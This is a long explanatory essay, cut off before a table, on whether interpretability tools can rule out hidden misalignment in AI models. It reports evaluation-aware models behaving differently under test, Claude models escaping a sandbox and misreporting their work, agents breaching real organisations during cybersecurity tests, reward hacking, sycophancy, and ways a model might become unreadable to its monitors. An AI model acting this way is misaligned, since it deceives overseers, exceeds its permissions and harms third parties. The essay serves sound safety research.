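Researchers steer the model against a direction associated with recognising tests. They find this direction as they would for a simple probe, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether an agent recognises that it is being tested.

Suppose that, at one layer, the activations average [1.4, 1.2, 0.9] on the prompts about tests and [1.0, 1.2, 0.6] on the matching ones. The difference, which points in the direction of test awareness, is

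v = [0.4, 0, 0.3]

Its length is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. The next step is to decide how much of it to remove. Anthropic scaled its directions so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of an activation in the middle layer of the model, then used a strength of 0.1. If the average length is 2, full strength means multiplying v by 4, which gives [1.6, 0, 1.2]. A tenth of that is [0.16, 0, 0.12], and the researchers subtract it from the activation at every token:

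[1.2, 1.5, 0.6] − [0.16, 0, 0.12] = [1.04, 1.5, 0.48]

The dot product with v falls from 0.66 to 0.56, so the signal is weaker but still there. In the real model, the researchers made such a change at every layer, so the effects could build up. They couldn't steer much more strongly, because the model began to produce garbled or otherwise odd outputs.

Anthropic steered the model with three directions, for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. For comparison, it also steered with directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. If disturbing the activations in any way made the model behave worse, these directions should have done so too.

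Suppressing each of the three directions made the model mention tests less often, which is some evidence that the method worked as intended. Misbehaviour rose by what Anthropic calls a moderate amount, shown only in charts, but stayed below the rates for Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any steering. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased most. Obedience to harmful instructions from the company deploying the model and deception of users increased less, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the signal suppressed, no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

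The simplest explanation is that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depends on recognising that it is being tested. Another possibility is that the direction for "this is a test" may overlap with one for "this request is suspicious", because tests of misuse are full of suspicious requests. Weakening the test direction would then make the model worse at noticing harmful requests in real use too. Control directions about trains can't rule this out. A better control would be a direction for suspicious requests that have nothing to do with testing.

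On either explanation, the experiment is moderately reassuring about Mythos Preview, because it found no severe misconduct hidden behind good test results. It is also incomplete, since the suppression was partial and the researchers used an early version of the model. Anthropic doesn't seem to have based its release decision on these results. It held the model back from the public mainly because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

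### The later Claude models

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. The company released the model anyway, with stricter safeguards for the public and fewer restrictions for approved users. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog that summarised the model's card, reports that the model had hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a particular risk. It actively exploited this awareness in about 6% of episodes. This apparently changed how the model presented its work, for instance by making it hedge more, but not the code itself.

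Anthropic later adopted a stricter measure of evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a definite choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more for each of four models.

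The table lists these shares alongside a behavioural test described in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic gave the models more than 1,800 tasks in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) that it had deliberately made easy to escape. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping.

| Model | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice | Tasks in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
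|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | – | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 32% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is not directly comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, because the first is a share of whole transcripts and the second is a share of single turns. If each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a seven-turn transcript would have a 42% chance of showing it at least once. The newer measure also counts awareness only when it is linked to a choice. The rise from 32% to 43% among the later models is a fairer comparison.

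Escapes from the sandbox became much rarer while test awareness rose, but the measured awareness can't explain most of the fall. It was nearly the same in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, yet escapes fell from 21% to 3.3%. The models could still have learned to behave only when they suspected a test, because awareness was measured in the audits and may have been higher in the sandbox.

Cheema mainly objects that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have granted, or it might agree to one because it thinks nobody could get hurt. Both responses would count equally towards the 43%.

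An outside experiment gives a rough estimate of the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and tested whether they cheated less when the prompt included a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But if it holds more widely, good behaviour in an obvious test is much weaker evidence for Fable 5.2 than it was for Fable 5.1.

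The experiment also shows how easily a person can overlook a lie. Fable 5.2 seemed to have hardly cheated on most of peralice's other tasks, and the few cases that the automatic graders flagged looked like false alarms. But when peralice compared the model's claims with its code, it turned out that the model had misreported the numbers the code used, and the differences affected what the solution did. Peralice used no white-box methods to find this.

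### The incidents of 2026

Models from more than one laboratory took unauthorised actions on real systems during tests in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes models that became focused on solving the evaluation and tried to access information about it. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

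Anthropic's white-box work had given a general warning. The Mythos Preview card described a model that searched for credentials and got round restrictions to finish a task, with signs that it internally represented the risk. The Mythos 5 card reported the same tendency two months later. But the behaviour was also visible in the transcripts, so Anthropic would have known of the tendency without interpretability.

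Knowing that a model sometimes goes too far is also not enough to predict that it will break into a company next month. Mistakes in setting up the tests were part of the cause, and reading a model's activations could not have revealed them.

Anthropic's reaction suggests that its audits had left it too confident. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk from misaligned actions by Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic later raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests. Those disclosures should have changed little if the audits had already established how far the models would go.

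White-box methods could be more useful in working out why such a breach happened. The model may have mistaken a real company's server for part of the exercise, or it may have recognised that the company was real and carried on, which would make it much more dangerous. The transcripts could look the same in both cases. The check for unspoken evaluation awareness is designed for this kind of question. The answer would also affect the choice of repair, because making a model less suspicious of tests might help in the first case but do nothing in the second.

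METR, an independent research organisation, examined the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic found a similar preoccupation with graders in Mythos Preview. METR drew its conclusion from what the agents did and wrote, so their motive was at least partly visible without examining model internals.

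### Outside checks on the developers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, so it may not apply to other companies' models. Google DeepMind's probes monitor users for cyberattack requests and don't examine the model's own tendencies before release. OpenAI's finding about the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is black-box evidence.

Outsiders have reviewed developers' documents more often than models' internals. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared that card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how transparent and verifiable the reports were and did not evaluate the models. Such a review can show that a developer left out a number, but not whether a feature labelled "concealment" represents concealment.

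METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusions that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and probably couldn't fully automate AI research at Anthropic. METR had worked with an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. thezvi got the impression that METR could run only a few tests and was relying on something close to anecdotes. METR's conclusions are about the model's abilities, so they don't confirm or refute what Anthropic says about its internals.

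Anthropic's main arguments in its April risk update were that earlier models had given no warning signs of dangerous goals in use and could not reliably hide such goals. The company said it was "further reassured" by what it called a limited amount of white-box investigation of recent models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the alignment assessment, which includes the white-box work, would probably have caught any severe and pervasive misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

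According to thezvi, Anthropic accepted in November that the greater abilities of Mythos 5.2 had weakened this claim, but kept its overall conclusion because it thought the other arguments were enough. That may well be right for Mythos 5.2, and thezvi broadly agreed. But thezvi worries about assessing each new model by how it differs from the last, because a company can dismiss one small change after another and keep relying on an argument that no longer holds.

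## Why finding nothing proves little

Anthropic's 24-hour review of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found no sign of coherent bad goals. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the review was to find such goals if the model had them.

### What a clean audit is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a serious hidden problem. Let r be the audit's recall, which here means the chance that it finds such a problem if there is one. If the audit never flags a healthy model, then

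chance of a problem after a clean audit = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

If 100 of 1,000 models (10%) have a serious hidden problem, an audit with 50% recall catches 50 of them and clears the other 50 along with the 900 healthy models. So 5.3% of the 950 models it clears have a problem. An audit with 90% recall would clear only 10 faulty models, which lowers the risk to 1.1%. False alarms barely change these figures. If the first audit also wrongly flagged 5% of healthy models, the 5.3% would become 5.5%.

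| Risk before the audit | Risk after a clean audit, 50% recall | 90% recall | 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

When the risk is small to begin with, a clean audit multiplies it by roughly the share of problems the audit misses. But people disagree a great deal about the starting risk. If an audit catches 90% of problems, a clean result lowers a 1% risk to about 0.1% and a 50% risk to about 9.1%, so two people who start from those estimates can both trust the audit and still disagree about releasing the model.

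Nobody knows the recall of an audit on an ordinary model, either. Suppose an auditor thinks recall is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The chance of missing a problem then averages 50%, so a clean result leaves a risk of 5.3%, the same as if recall were known to be 50%. But repeating the audit helps this auditor less. If recall were known to be 50% and the two audits were independent, two clean results would reduce the risk to 2.7%. For the unsure auditor, they reduce it only to 4.4%, because an audit with 10% recall would usually miss a problem twice.

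The blind audits give some idea of realistic detection rates. In the hidden-objective game, agents with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) but no access to training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs. At a 12% detection rate, one run that finds nothing lowers a 10% risk of a serious problem only to 8.9%. Twenty independent runs that all find nothing would lower it to about 0.9%. But if half of all serious problems were of a kind that NLAs never describe, no number of runs could bring the risk below 5.3%.

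A warning sign is much more informative than a clean result, because auditors can investigate it with other methods until they are fairly sure what it means, while a clean result gives them nothing in particular to check. For this reason, Neel Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out. One researcher who replied to him doubted that it would be useful even for demonstrating misalignment, because people may not accept that a model is deceptive without evidence from its behaviour.

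### Nanda's reasons for doubt

In a May 2025 post, Nanda gives several reasons to expect that interpretability will keep missing things. He criticises the view, which he once held, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He edited the post after realising that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable way to detect deception.

Nanda's post is mainly about superintelligence, meaning systems far smarter than any person. Powerful AI in Amodei's sense could be far less capable, and Nanda expects such earlier systems to be much easier to evaluate. His conclusion therefore applies less strongly to Amodei's goal, although most of his reasons would hold even if the model were no smarter than its auditors.

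Finding nothing proves little partly because the tools miss features. A model may spread a concept over many neurons, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) always leaves some of the activation unexplained, and researchers can misread the features they do find. Anthropic later had this problem with Mythos Preview, when an NLA picked up reasoning about a grader but the SAE had no feature for it.

Researchers also lack a ground truth, an independent record of what a model is computing, to check their explanations against. They have to rely on substitutes such as reconstruction scores, which can mislead, as Bazzani and Mossing found with NLAs.

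Models also seem to have what Nanda calls a long tail, a huge mass of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned habits alongside some clean structure. For example, a model might add most numbers by a general method but have memorized a few sums. An explanation of the general method would look very accurate on average but be wrong about those sums.

Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, though he says he can't be sure. This seems plausible for deception that requires planning, but less so for a fault like giving retired people worse financial advice, which might come from a few habits learned from bad websites. So even if Nanda is right about deception, many of the other problems that count toward "most" could still be hidden in the long tail.

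Nanda's central objection is that proving a negative is hard. To rule out having overlooked a circuit for deception, researchers would have to know that they had understood enough of the model, and he asks whether enough would be 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

He also worried about scale, because most of the best results came from toy models or older language models. He thought researchers could overcome this, but only with a lot of labour from other language models, whose mistakes would introduce more errors. This reason has weakened the most since then, because Anthropic has now used SAEs and NLAs on its frontier models, although running a tool on a large model is much easier than understanding the model.

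Finally, a capable model could learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Nanda conceded this may be harder than faking outputs, and whether training has this effect is an empirical question.

Nanda says he has limited confidence in his forecast because it covers decades of future research. He makes an explicit exception for research by large numbers of AI systems. Thousands of years' worth of their work could produce breakthroughs he can't foresee, or make brute force practical, such as inspecting every feature of an SAE in detail. In a footnote, he says that relying on such systems may be the only route to high reliability. But people would first have to make those systems safe enough to trust with this research, and they would need some other way to check that.

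### The same standard for black-box tests

People often turn to interpretability because a deceptive model could pass any test of behaviour. Nanda calls this an isolated demand for rigour, because they hold black-box methods to a standard that they don't apply to interpretability. Interpretability has serious weaknesses even when a model is hiding nothing, so anyone who rejects behavioural tests because they can't give near certainty should reject interpretability too.

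He also thinks people underrate what black-box methods can do. Testers can edit a model's chain of thought so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested. They can question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or train a copy to be more forthcoming. The blind audits published since mostly support him, because the best tools in the AuditBench comparison were black-box.

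One commenter pointed out in reply that companies train their products to seem friendly far more thoroughly than researchers train test models. A commercial model's internals could therefore be a better guide than its words, even if the opposite was true in the experiments. This is a good reason to expect white-box methods to do better on commercial models than on test models with planted faults, but it doesn't show that they would find most major problems.

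Nanda's tentative standard was a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. As a rough equivalent, an auditor who wants to lower a risk estimate from 10% to 0.1% needs a recall of about 99.1%. No white-box tool in the AuditBench comparison reached 52%, and the faults there were relatively simple. These results also fall far short of Amodei's easier standard of "high probability".

Nanda would rather combine many imperfect methods, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious problem, and a behavioural test and a white-box audit each find half of all such problems. If both find nothing, the risk falls to 5.3% if they always miss the same problems, but to 2.7% if their misses are independent. A white-box tool can therefore be worth using even when it is less accurate than the black-box tests, provided it makes different mistakes.

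### How much of a model researchers understand

Finding no problems in a model would be stronger evidence that it has none if researchers understood nearly all of the model. Several measures of how much they understand suggest very different levels of understanding.

The simplest reason is that most of a model's features may still be undiscovered. On Amodei's figures, the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were at most about 3% of the total, though his total of a billion or more is a guess. That 3% could account for much more than 3% of what the model does, because some features matter far more than others and an SAE learns common features first, since they do the most to reduce its error. The missing features would mostly be rare ones, so a search could still miss a rare and dangerous behaviour.

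Reconstruction error measures what an SAE leaves out of the activations. Anthropic reported in 2024 that its SAEs captured at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations at one layer, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Even a much better score can be misleading. The toy SAE described earlier turned the activation [0.9, 0.1, 0.4] into [0.88, 0, 0.385]. The squared error is about 0.011 and the squared length of the original is 0.98, so the reconstruction captures about 99% of it, but the middle entry is now zero. If the model used that entry to represent an intention to deceive, someone studying only the reconstruction would miss it.

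Claflin similarly complains in *Feature Integration Spaces* that SAEs with accurate reconstructions still produce features with mixed meanings and cause strange errors in behaviour. Researchers can measure the effect on behaviour by running a model on the reconstructions instead of its real activations. When OpenAI researchers did this in 2024 with GPT-4 and an SAE of 16 million features, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

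Circuit tracing has a more ambitious aim, which is to explain how a model arrived at a particular answer. In March 2025, the Anthropic researchers who had traced the "Dallas" to "Austin" circuit said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An auditor can't examine only the prompts the method explains well.

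Some of a model may never become readable. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, as saying that a large fraction of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

A commenter on Nanda's post proposed a way around the problem. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they wouldn't have to prove that the other 0.1% was harmless. They could build a new version from only the parts they understood and use that instead, which would leave out any deception circuit they had failed to find.

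Another commenter accepted this in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny model parts researchers had tried to explain. The GPT-4 experiment shows that a version built only from the understood parts would currently be so much worse than the original that few people would want to use it.

In another reply, a commenter raised a deeper objection. Researchers may count something as understood when a reconstruction reproduces it, but the reconstruction can carry information they haven't noticed. In the toy example, a person would read both "1.10 times cat" and "1.13 times cat" as a text about cats, while later layers of the model might respond to the difference. A feature's label can also be slightly wrong, and many small heuristics that each make sense could together produce something nobody expected. The commenter put the chance that a superintelligence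 could get something harmful past people in this way at more than 0.1%, which is already too high for Nanda's threshold. The commenter agreed that a stricter definition of understanding might solve part of the problem, but doubted that anyone could reach 99.9% on it.

### Are neural networks already clean?

Most of these measures come from tools that replace a network with an easier approximation. If the network is readable as it stands, the poor scores may be due more to the tools than to how hard models are to understand. Cammarata made this case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and they could not yet explain the other 2% to 4%.

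To see what a pole is, it helps to know how a neuron works in a model like this. Each neuron computes two numbers from the text, usually called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z × σ(z)

Here σ is the same function as in the deception probe. If the gate is 2, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so an up value of 1.5 gives an activation of 2.64 and an up value of −1.5 gives −2.64. If the gate is −2, SiLU is only −0.24, and the activation is fairly small for either up value. A neuron can therefore fire strongly in a positive or a negative direction, called its two poles, and different texts may cause each.

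Counting the two ends, or poles, of each neuron separately makes the result sound a little stronger than it is. A neuron that responds to boats at one pole and tax law at the other would count as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and many of those could have two different jobs in total.

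It is still a striking change from 2023. Cammarata recalls that Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small language model that year on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

Cammarata thinks that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed from a single idea, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then learned "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", some random-looking strings in web addresses, and some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, both involved words beginning with "pr".

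He also revisited InceptionV1, the image model that had led many researchers to think networks were tangled. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. This is probably his best evidence that poor design caused some of the apparent tangling, though the model only classifies images and can't plan or deceive.

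Cammarata's most important claim for auditors is that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people worry about. He compares the task to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each piece or answer limits what the rest can be. In a nearly finished jigsaw, a missing piece leaves a visible hole. If the same were true of networks, researchers would know where they hadn't looked, and failing to find deception in a complete map would be real evidence that it wasn't there. No other proposal answers Nanda's point about proving a negative so directly. Cammarata calls the last step of his argument, that this might be most of what researchers need, highly speculative.

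### Testing the neuron claim

The essay was informal and relied heavily on judgement. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on a newer open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata was one of the researchers, all of whom work at Goodfire.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's "experts", which are subnetworks it uses selectively. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. The model therefore seems to depend mainly on neurons that are firing strongly, which are also the easiest to describe. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Another model could use a description alone to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate a neuron's strong activity well enough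 to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing that neuron.

These are better tests than asking whether a label looks sensible, because a wrong description would usually predict badly. But they measure average performance on ordinary text. If a model did something harmful once in every million tokens, and switching off the weak activations removed that behaviour entirely, the average loss would hardly change. A small rise in loss therefore can't show that the weak activations are harmless. Random text is also an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A description that said only "Colorado" would miss that role but still separate passages about Colorado from nearly everything else. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have genuinely unrelated meanings.

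Researchers outside Goodfire found further support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done under a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but that most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

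In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B helps the model produce the word "John", both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire doesn't mention "John". An auditor relying on that description would not know what the neuron does, although its role is quite easy to see from its output.

### What the critics dispute

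An OpenAI employee suggested that people might remember Cammarata's essay as a major moment in scientific history, while others were openly sceptical. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that its definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and that several of its examples still looked like mixtures of meanings.

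Cammarata partly concedes the point about definitions in a footnote, where he writes that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it and on what they count as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Researchers could count that as one concept with related associations or as three concepts, and Cammarata doesn't think the choice matters much.

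*NeuronScope* (2026), by contrast, divided neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B into about five clusters of meaning each, on average. It used AI agents that first break a neuron's behaviour into small testable conditions. The result shows that whether a neuron has "one main job" depends partly on how finely researchers separate meanings. It doesn't refute Cammarata, because the method is designed to separate shades of meaning, and because the model is smaller than Qwen3-32B and he expects larger models to have narrower neurons. An auditor mainly needs to know whether a neuron's label leaves out anything dangerous, which is more likely when the label is broad.

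The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of labels. Even a large sample of ordinary text would probably leave out a hidden trigger. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for surprising behaviour in new situations, and asks how well Goodfire's descriptions would hold up on jailbreaks, gibberish, odd tokens that make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt. The blogger also proposes a sensible minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

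A complete catalogue of neurons would also describe only part of a language model. Attention layers move information between words, and a running total of activations, called the residual stream, carries it from layer to layer. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need a different tool for each of these, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

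Combinations of neurons, Nanda's deeper worry, are harder still to understand. Even GPT-2 XL, tiny by current standards, has enough neurons to form about 47 billion pairs. Most pairs probably do nothing interesting together, and Cammarata would reply that researchers can trace the circuits that actually connect them. But a harmful behaviour might need dozens of neurons. If it involved 20, and researchers had an independent 97% chance of understanding each one, they would understand all 20 only about 54% of the time. They might not need all 20 to notice something wrong, though, and the jigsaw argument suggests that the chances are not independent, because understanding some neurons should help with the others.

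Even the small unexplained share, 2% to 4%, would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles in a model with a million neurons, since each neuron has two poles. Hindustan Times wrote that it was too early to say whether the approach would scale to frontier models, although Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

The best way to judge how much this matters for safety is to test whether neurons help people find problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples and tested how well they detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

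Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been given extra training, which is the most relevant result for Amodei's goal. The auditing method compares each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, which doesn't have the hidden behaviour. A company auditing a new frontier model could compare it with earlier versions, but it wouldn't know which of them, if any, were free of the problem.

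## Whether internals stay readable as models are trained

Amodei's argument depends on a model's internals being harder to fake than its behaviour. The usual reason for believing this is that developers reward a model for what it writes and does, so training pushes its outputs towards whatever scores well, which can include the mere appearance of good behaviour. Developers don't reward the model for having activations that appear harmless, and a model that plans to mislead a user presumably has to represent the plan somewhere in its internals.

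If this is right, the advantage of reading activations comes from how developers train models, and a developer who began rewarding models for innocent-looking activations could lose that advantage.

### Interpretability as a test set

Machine-learning researchers normally train a model on one set of data, the training set, and measure its performance on another, the test set, which was not used in training. A spam filter that has memorised its training emails will do perfectly on those and badly on new ones, and only the test set will reveal the problem. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei proposed using interpretability as a test set. The methods that shape a model's behaviour, such as rewarding answers that people like, would act as the training set, and interpretability would check whether they had worked.

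Amodei drew two rules from this. Developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on the output of interpretability tools, because the tools then stop being an independent check. They should also avoid using the tools too many times in one training run to decide what to change, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the training. He expected this leak to weaken the check much more slowly than direct training would.

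Repeatedly consulting an audit can also do harm, though the reason is less obvious because training doesn't reward the model for its activations. Suppose 100 models each have a hidden fault, and an audit detects the fault in 90. The developers of those 90 change the training data, retrain and repeat the audit. Each attempt has a 20% chance of removing the fault, a 10% chance of leaving the fault but changing the model enough that the audit no longer detects it, and a 70% chance of leaving the fault detectable.

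The first attempt repairs 18 models and leaves 9 with a fault that the audit now misses. If the developers continue until every model passes, they will have repaired 60 and hidden the fault in 30. The audit missed another 10 at the start, so 40 of the 100 faulty models still have the fault when they pass. The audit's recall was 90% on the original models, but the whole process fixes only 60% of the faults.

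The number of models left with a hidden fault depends on how often a change hides a fault instead of repairing it. If repairs were 20 times as common as hidden faults, only about 4 of the 90 models would end up with a hidden fault. Developers don't know this ratio for a real model, which is a good reason to keep at least one tool out of training and save it for the final audit.

Anthropic followed the rule against direct training when training Claude Mythos Preview. But it used features to find and fix some problems during training, so a clean result from the same features at the end is somewhat weaker evidence than one from a tool it hadn't used that way.

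### The case for training on internal signals

The interpretability start-up Goodfire wants developers to use a model's internal signals during training. It argues that developers currently choose the data and rewards but discover only afterwards what the model has learned. Its earlier work, *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reward a model for hallucinating less, and Goodfire reported that the probes still worked as monitors after that training.

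Some requirements are hard to express by rewarding outputs. A model that screens job applications can often tell an applicant's gender, but it shouldn't use that to decide who gets an interview. The score it gives one applicant doesn't show whether it used gender.

On 5 November 2026, Goodfire published a much broader set of experiments. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to train models not to cheat, flatter, give harmful answers or rely on misleading clues in images. The models were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

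In the cheating experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. One file held the exact answer, and the model had instructions not to open it. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also earn the full reward honestly by noticing this. The reward was 1 for a solution on the first attempt, 0.9 for one on the second, and 0 for failure.

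The researchers had the model try each problem 32 times and used a probe to score every try for signs of cheating. They then changed the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − 0.4 × s

Here s is how far the probe's score lies above the average of the 32 tries, in standard deviations. Suppose the model opens the forbidden file and solves the problem at once, with s = 1.5. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.4. An honest try that needed two attempts and has s = −0.5 rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so training now favours honesty. (The researchers reduced the 0.4 when the rewards for a problem hardly differed.)

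They also tested the trained models on chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file containing the solution. The models had not trained on these puzzles.

| Model | Opened the forbidden file, arithmetic | Solved honestly, arithmetic | Opened the forbidden file, chess | Solved honestly, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| After ordinary training | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
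| After training with the probe penalty | Almost never | 96% to 98% | 0.4% at most | 48% to 71% |

These are large effects, and the chess results suggest that the models learned something more general than avoiding one file. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect, so the information in the probe mattered. But this kind of cheating is easy to see, because the transcript records which files the model opened. Fel and colleagues compared their method with discarding attempts in which the model opened the file, which worked in only one run out of three. A more demanding test would compare their method with a direct penalty for opening the file. If that penalty worked equally well, a developer would not need the probe here.

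False alarms also do more harm during training than in an audit, because they affect what the model learns. By default, the experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) apply a penalty when a probe's score passes a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate. The penalty is as large as the reward for a correct answer, so if that false-positive rate held in training, about one honest solution in 20 would earn nothing.

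The experiment on flattery makes a better case for internal signals, because the problem was hard to find in the data. Fel and colleagues studied a stage of training in which OLMo 3, an open model, is trained on pairs of replies, one marked as better. This stage made the model much more likely to abandon an answer when a user insisted it was wrong. Yet another language model classified fewer than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than preferred ones. Removing suspicious pairs from the data did little to reduce the problem.

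The researchers instead penalised the model when its preference between two replies depended on an internal direction for sycophancy. Sycophancy stayed close to its earlier level, and the model kept nearly all the other benefits of the training. The method also worked on models of 13 and 32 billion parameters.

A medical experiment made a little progress on problems that nobody had labelled. Researchers trained an image classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did. A classifier can score perfectly on such data by detecting the drain. The ordinary version was right only 33.3% of the time in the group of test patients where it did worst.

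Claude Opus 5.5 then rated 120 sparse-autoencoder features by how likely they were to mark something other than evidence of the disease. Without any labels for drains, it picked out features for tubes, electrode leads and text at the edge of the image. Penalising reliance on these features raised accuracy in the worst group to about 56% or more, which matched training on balanced data. However, Claude was told to look for misleading clues and which disease the classifier was supposed to detect, which is far more information than an auditor of a general-purpose model has.

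### Whether the probes still work afterwards

A model could get a good score from a probe because it behaves better, or because its internals have changed so that the probe no longer recognises the behaviour. Fel and colleagues checked for this by running the trained models on transcripts and answers that the researchers had already labelled. They tested the original probe, then trained a new one on the changed activations.

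The results depended heavily on how training used the probe. In most versions, the probe's score affected only the reward, so training made low-scoring replies more likely. In others, training also adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the score of the same text. The table gives balanced accuracy for cheating and AUROC for harmful answers, and chance is 0.5 for both.

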